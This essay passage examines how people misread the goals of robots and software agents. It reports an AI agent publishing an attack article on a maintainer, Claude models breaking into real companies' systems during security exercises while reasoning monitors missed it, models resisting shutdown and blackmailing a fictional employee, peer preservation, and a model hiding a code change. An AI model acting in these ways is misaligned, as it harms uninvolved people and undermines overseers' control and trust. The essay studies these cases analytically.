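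A trial should compare the new behaviour with the old one, in which the robot stops a metre away, faces the person and stays silent. Researchers could recruit adults for a study of phone navigation and warn them in the consent form that something unexpected may happen. In a narrow lane closed to everyone else, the researchers would ask the participant by phone message to stop and read something, and the robot would come up from behind. Each person could take part only once, because afterwards they would expect a robot.

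The woman in Macau went to hospital, so the first participants should be people without heart problems or a high risk of falling. Older volunteers should join once the early results look safe, because a design that works only for students would not help the people who need it most.

In half of the runs with each behaviour, the robot would wait for the participant to make room and then pass. In the other half, the operator would make it follow the participant at a distance after they walked on. With the new behaviour, the robot would play the same message in both cases. This would show whether the design helps people tell a robot that wants to pass from one that is following them, or just calms them down. A robot that reassured everybody would produce very few false alarms, but a stalker could use it to follow people without alarming them.

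Half a minute after the participant noticed the robot, or at the end of the run if they never did, a researcher would ask what it had been doing and what it would do next. Open questions are better here than a list of answers, which might put the idea of a threat into people's heads. Two people who didn't know which version the participant had met would then sort the answers. The main measures would be:

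| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Correct goal inference | The participant describes a waiting robot as waiting to pass, or a following robot as following |
| False alarm | The participant thinks a waiting robot was stalking, threatening or spying on them |
| Startle | The participant visibly flinches within a second of noticing the robot, or their heart rate jumps |

If 30% of people take the old robot's waiting as hostile and the new behaviour halves that, researchers would need about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing two behaviours with two goals requires four groups, or about 480 people. The difference between the two behaviours in the share of people who spotted the follower would still have a margin of error of up to about 13 percentage points, so researchers could miss a small loss of vigilance.

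The researchers should decide in advance what would count as success. A reasonable rule is to adopt the new behaviour only if false alarms clearly fall, startle doesn't increase, and people are still about as good at noticing when the robot really is following them. The spoken message is most likely to fail. If it startles people more than silence does, the researchers should drop it and test the distance and the turned body without it.

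## How are the actions of software agents misread?

A software agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks such as fixing code or shopping online. People who encounter a robot can see it, and may also see the person controlling it, but they see only a software agent's traces, such as a login, a message or a changed file. From these, they have to work out the agent's goal and whether the traces came from a person, a person using a program, or a program that nobody is watching.

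Knowing whether a person or an AI agent wrote a message can change how frightening it is. In February 2026, MJ Rathbun published an angry 1,100-word article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib. Shambaugh had already recognised Rathbun as an AI agent, so he didn't think an obsessive person might be coming to hurt him, according to his account on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He still considered the article a serious attack on his reputation.

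### The agent and the maintainer

The dispute began over a minor speed improvement. Rathbun's account offered matplotlib a code change for a problem the project had labelled a "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh rejected it because the project accepted contributions only from people, according to a news report listed in the AI Incident Database. Rathbun replied with a link to the article, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" (Gizmodo), which accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

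Shambaugh later estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the article without its operator directing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person had been posing as an AI. His evidence against an impostor includes the agent's activity record. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in. But the record is weak evidence of whether the operator ordered the attack, since the operator could have messaged the agent at any time.

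The operator then came forward anonymously. In a statement on The Shamblog, they described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, submit fixes and blog often about its work. When it reported someone's comment, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared.

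One line of the denial, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", is literally an admission, but the surrounding sentences make it very likely that a "not" is missing. Outsiders can't check, because the only public record of the agent's activity is what it did on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code.

The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, push back and never stand down, along with a blunt instruction to behave decently. By writing the article, the agent followed some of these instructions and broke another. The operator may never have asked for an attack, but the agent had orders to blog, answer critics without checking first and hold its ground, so it needed little further prompting to write one.

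It isn't clear whether the operator wrote all of those orders. The agent could edit the file, and the operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. Rathbun's own account doesn't settle the question, because in one comment it wrote both that its operator had since told it not to waste effort arguing with maintainers and that it had deployed itself.

"Intent" here could mean the agent's goal, which was probably to get the code accepted, or the operator's purpose, which was to run an experiment. Neither requires any ill will towards Shambaugh. Gizmodo thought it "a bit much" to say that the agent had cyberbullied him. That may be fair to the agent, but it is a weaker defence of the operator, who left the agent running for six days after the article appeared and didn't explain why.

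Shambaugh argues that an agent's exact degree of autonomy makes little difference to victims, because personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace either way. The degree of autonomy does matter for prevention. Holding operators responsible is the remedy for attacks they ordered, but if the agent drifted into the attack, operators also need to review what their agents write before it becomes public.

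### Break-ins during an exercise

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth case that its first search had missed. All four happened during security exercises in which the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice machine. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

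In one case, the model downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. Anyone at the company who noticed would have correctly called this an attack, but they could hardly have guessed that the model was trying to win a training exercise against a fictional firm with a similar name.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The first description was the reverse of a hostile reading, since Anthropic had accepted Claude's own innocent explanation.

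The investigators then restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they were given, which tested directly what would make them act differently. Nobody can do this with a passer-by's encounter with a robot, because it happens only once.

The three incidents that Anthropic examined in depth had different explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise included the company. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. It may have stopped by luck, because it carried on in most of the reruns.

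The most worrying model was Claude Mythos 5, which put harmful software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown single pieces of that evidence without the events leading up to them. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

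Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. On this evidence, anyone who suspected Claude of secretly working against its makers would have been mistaken. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models, but the company has also given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate.

The absence of malice doesn't make the conduct acceptable. The law punishes drivers who run red lights even if they only wanted to get to work on time. The organisations that Claude broke into had not agreed to take part in an exercise, and their losses didn't depend on its motives. If a model sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder, a detective who followed it up would waste the same number of hours whether the model was lying, confused or trying to finish a task.

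Better isolation would have prevented the four break-ins, but it isn't a complete solution, because testers sometimes give a model internet access deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one such case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

The model's explanations could mislead software as well as people. New monitoring programs that read a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tested them, because they accepted the model's reasoning that its environment was simulated. In a replica of that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was a simulation. That was true of the replica, so these figures may not predict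 the models' behaviour on the real internet.

### Chimps, actors and scheming

Researchers can misread AI models too. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise studies of "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want a model to have. They compare these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Trainers wrote down the most impressive signs and ignored the rest. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with a chimp called Nim Chimpsky and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the chimp.

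Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that too much of the evidence for scheming is anecdotal, many studies have no proper control condition, few explain what would count as scheming, and the language often overstates the results.

Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a study in which models played chess against a strong program. They accept that OpenAI's o3 was cheating when it tried to rewrite the position on the board, which it did in 74% of games. But the study's definition of a "hack" also covered unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might simply have played badly. This definition seems to build intentionality bias into the scoring rules.

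An alarming story can hide an ordinary result. If a model is told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better, it may waver between them, and nobody would worry. But when a model is told to finish its work and also to let itself be switched off, the same wavering is reported in the news as a machine refusing to die. Models have also been compared to actors, who can play gangsters without being violent in their own lives.

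The demand for control conditions is reasonable, and Anthropic's reruns roughly meet it. The comparison with actors is less reassuring, because an actor's gun fires blanks, while an agent that plays a hacker while connected to the internet can break into a real company. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

### Why did some models resist being switched off?

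In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models, o3 in particular, interfered with the shutdown. Many people took this as a sign that the models wanted to survive.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies why models behave as they do, repeated the test with small changes to the instructions. They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it immediately took the step that would shut it down, so even a brief look around counted against it. Each version ran 1,000 times:

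| What the instructions said about shutdown | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

Gemini also complied every time the shutdown came after it had finished the problems. With the clearer instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model stopped resisting too, in at least 500 runs each. If the models had been determined to survive, the threat of replacement should have made them resist more.

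In the second version, Gemini did not comply immediately in 16% of runs. In 89% of those, or about 140 of the 1,000 runs, its written reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. Anthropic has found that a model's reasoning may not reveal why it acts, but here the effect of changing the instructions is consistent with the written reasoning.

A model with a perfect score may still resist occasionally. If it resists with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing no resistance in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 runs, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. A perfect score over 1,000 runs is therefore compatible with a resistance rate of up to about three in 1,000, which could mean thousands of cases if a company gave a million such orders. The score also applies only to that test.

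Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models had a will to survive, and they agreed that the models were mostly trying to finish the task. But when they tried a similar instruction, it didn't eliminate resistance in every model. The DeepMind team then tested Palisade's wording and found it worked less well than their own. Palisade also argued that enough searching can turn up a prompt that removes almost any particular behaviour, so finding one doesn't explain the behaviour.

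People still disagree about how reassuring the simpler explanation is. Being switched off would stop a model from finishing almost any task, so it can have a reason to resist shutdown even if it doesn't value its own existence. On one view, people should therefore worry about a model that resists shutdown just to finish some maths problems, and an instruction not to resist won't cover all the other unwanted things a model might do to finish a job. The opposing view is that a model which drops the behaviour when someone states the priorities clearly is much safer than one with a lasting goal of its own. The two sides could test this by training a goal into a model, instead of writing it in the prompt, and seeing whether clear instructions still override it.

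In earlier Anthropic tests, models threatened with replacement blackmailed a fictional employee, and most still did so when the replacement shared their goals. This behaviour is harder to explain as a conflict between two instructions, though Summerfield and colleagues note that the scenario pushed the model towards blackmail and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal. Anthropic now believes the behaviour came from online text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, people who portrayed machines as hostile helped produce the behaviour they feared. The company says it has removed the behaviour from newer models.

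University of California researchers have reported "peer preservation", in which models act to protect other models. Fortune (2026) quotes their suggestions that this could reflect an aversion to harming other agents, or "AI solidarity". It could also come from patterns in human writing. The behaviour was more common when the scenario mentioned other models, but mentioning them may also hint at what the story is about, much as Nim's trainers gave him cues. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of models acting against users' instructions, including one that hid a code change. These case studies show that concealment can happen, but they don't measure how often.

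### How an agent can identify itself

Most people who come across an agent will never see its instructions or reasoning, so they need a simpler way to identify it. Browsers already send websites a line of text called a user-agent string, which names the program making the request. An agent can put its own name there, but nothing stops it from using another program's name, so the string is reliable only when the sender is honest.

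A signed request is harder to fake. Web Bot Auth, a method that internet engineers have been developing for automated visitors, uses a pair of matching keys. The organisation behind an agent keeps one key secret and publishes the other at a web address it controls. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. An impostor who copies the agent's name can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. The signature also covers the name of the site and a time limit, so a stolen signature soon expires.

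The company that built the agent may hold the key, rather than the person using it. A site's operators may therefore also want to know the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and have a contact who can stop the agent.

| Information | What it tells a site or person | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | Which program the visitor claims to be | Whether the claim is true |
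| Signed request | Whose key signed the request | Whose orders the agent is following |
| Named principal | Who should answer for the agent | What the principal wants |
| Contact | Whom to ask to stop it | Whether anybody there is paying attention |

MJ Rathbun had a name, a blog and a profile that hinted it was a software agent, but nothing identified the person behind it. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so none of those companies could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their operators, and that require platforms to enforce this. He contrasts his case with one involving Ars Technica, a news site that published quotations an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. In that case, readers knew whom to blame, and the reporter apologised.

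Some operators have good reasons to stay anonymous. As a compromise, a platform such as GitHub could record who runs each agent but disclose it only after a serious complaint. This would work like the registration numbers that Froomkin and Colangelo propose for robots. It would do little about people who run agents on their own computers and publish on their own sites.

### Amazon and Perplexity

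A company may not want its agent to be recognisable. Perplexity, an American AI company, makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store, according to a case summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon also says that Perplexity disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

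Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when its Comet browser was shopping on a person's behalf and for refusing to stop (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). Perplexity called this an "alarming expansion" of a law against breaking and entering (Bloomberg Law, *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case*, 2026).

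Amazon has practical reasons for wanting to know which visitors are AI agents. It says it must filter out AI traffic before it charges advertisers, and that Perplexity's Comet browser creates privacy risks, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon also argues website owners should set the terms on which agents enter. A customer might reply that they are the one making the purchase, and that how they shop is their own business.

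In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon an injunction that would have barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's store while the case continued (Sheridan, Brooks et al., 2026). An appeals court overturned it on 4 August. The court reasoned that the user is the one visiting the store, because the user's browser contacts Amazon's computers and Perplexity's servers don't. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity's position, says this made questions about the AI's "intent" irrelevant. The court left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service by other legal means, and said it was not creating new rules for AI agents.

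On 10 September, the appeals court again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). By 21 September, Amazon was back in court, alleging that Perplexity had told the appeals judges something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If the allegation concerns whether Perplexity's servers contact Amazon's, it could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on that point. Amazon has also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store.

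The ruling doesn't settle whether agents should identify themselves. Blocking those that do gives the rest a reason to hide, and hiding is a useful warning sign only where honest agents have little reason to do it. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a shop, and ten of them are harmful and don't identify themselves. If the shop welcomes agents and 90% of the harmless ones identify themselves, 99 harmless agents remain unidentified. About 9% of the unidentified agents are then harmful, which may justify a closer look. If the shop blocks every agent it recognises and only 10% of the harmless ones still identify themselves, the harmful share of unidentified agents falls to about 1%.

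Agents that do harm, whether deliberately or by mistake, may also identify themselves. If Claude had signed its requests during the exercises, the companies it broke into would have known to call Anthropic. But Anthropic's staff might have sincerely answered that the model was in a sealed test environment. Anthropic didn't identify the fourth incident, which took place in January 2026, until August.

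A site could ask agents to state their purpose, but it couldn't check the answers in advance. It can more easily limit what each agent can do. If an agent is allowed to look up prices and fill a basket, but needs its user's approval to pay and can't reach other customers' records, it can do much less damage when somebody misjudges its purpose.
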